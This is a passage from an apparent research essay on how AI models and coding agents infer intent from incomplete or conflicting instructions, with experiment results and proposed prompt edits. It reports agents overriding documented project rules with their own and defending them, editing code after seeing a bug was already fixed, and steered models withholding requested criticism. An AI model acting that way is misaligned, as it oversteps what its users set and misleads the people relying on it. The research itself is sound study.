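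In the other version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and each question lost 5. Relying on the usual inference with Lisa loses an average of 3.3 points per incomplete instruction ((4 × 10 − 8 × 10)/12), while asking earns 5. With Pia, the inference earns 10. The best strategy is therefore to question Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never to question Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
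| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 showed the greatest awareness of the difference and never asked Lisa anything. But the ratings and questions come from separate sessions, and asking for a rating may have prompted the model to consider each speaker's reliability. Collecting both in one session would be a better test.

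Coding agents provide more direct evidence. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually followed the outdated file even though it reported the conflict. It's unclear whether it knew what the team wanted. In one reply, it wrote that the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", which implies that the code was the mistake. An agent that believes this and follows the file is acting on its inference about what the team wants, even if that inference is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides clearer evidence, since it sometimes edited code after recognising that the bug was already fixed.

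In 5 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the agent never ran the test that would have revealed the missing requirement. In 21, the agent ran a test that printed the violation, but didn't correct it in any of its four submissions. Some of those agents may have overlooked the printed line, so it is weaker evidence that the agent knew about the violation than a reply in which the agent describes the conflict itself.

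The two failures call for different remedies. More facts won't help a model that can already identify the purpose, but a clear instruction to act on it might. In Kwon's experiment, an explicit instruction raised one model's share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. The vaguer advice to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share to 45%, apparently because the model treated it as an invitation to help.

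### When the literal reading is right

Literal Lisa is a reason not to assume that more inference is always better. Claude Opus 4.5 still made the usual inference in 92.4% of the cases where her earlier instructions suggested it would probably be wrong. Users can be like Lisa. A developer who writes "sort by last name" may have left out the rule for ties because any order will do, or because they forgot it. If nothing in the project settles the question, doing only what the words require and mentioning the gap is a sound response. Grice's account doesn't support a guess there, because the developer and the model share too little knowledge.

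Guessing also caused the most common failure in Liu and colleagues' audit. In 25 of the 100 runs, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it over several submissions. By comparison, it left a printed violation uncorrected in 21 runs.

It may be hard to make a model infer more without making it intrude more. When Kwon steered models towards giving recognition, the models also withheld criticism from people who had asked for it. In two Qwen models, the share of those people who got feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. *PASK* (2026), which tests assistants that offer help unprompted, found that many models are good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. Qwen3.5-Flash scored 29.1 when the user needed help and 93.1 when the user didn't. Simply making it offer help more often would probably raise the first score and lower the second.

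Ranking inputs has a similar justification. As Xu and Wu acknowledge, it guards against planted instructions, and giving instruction files authority lets a team's conventions take effect. An agent that dropped a rule whenever the code seemed to suggest another purpose would be easier to mislead.

### Four edits to one prompt

An experimenter could compare the explanations on a single failure. Suppose an instruction file contains the instruction "Sort names in Python's default string order," and an agent asked for a customer list writes a program that puts "adams" after "Zhang". Each edit below should fix the program if the explanation beside it is right.

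| Edit | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Add that reception looks callers up alphabetically | The agent lacked a fact |
| Let the agent depart from an instruction that defeats its purpose, if it reports doing so | The agent keeps to the letter even when it knows the purpose |
| Replace "default string order" with other words for the same order | The phrase recalled a stock line of code |
| Move the instruction to a document that the agent opens with a tool | The file outranked other information |

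Each version would need many runs, as would the original prompt and one with a harmless edit of similar length. The first two edits should also be tried together. If neither works alone but the combination does, the agent needed both the fact and permission to act on it. The third edit needs care, because "capital letters before lower-case ones" describes the same order but also makes the problem easier to see.

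If giving the agent permission fixes the program, the experimenter will know that the agent could serve the purpose and was holding back, but not that training taught it to hold back. Showing that would take a comparison like Yoon and colleagues', with the same model trained under two different rewards and then given the same customer list.
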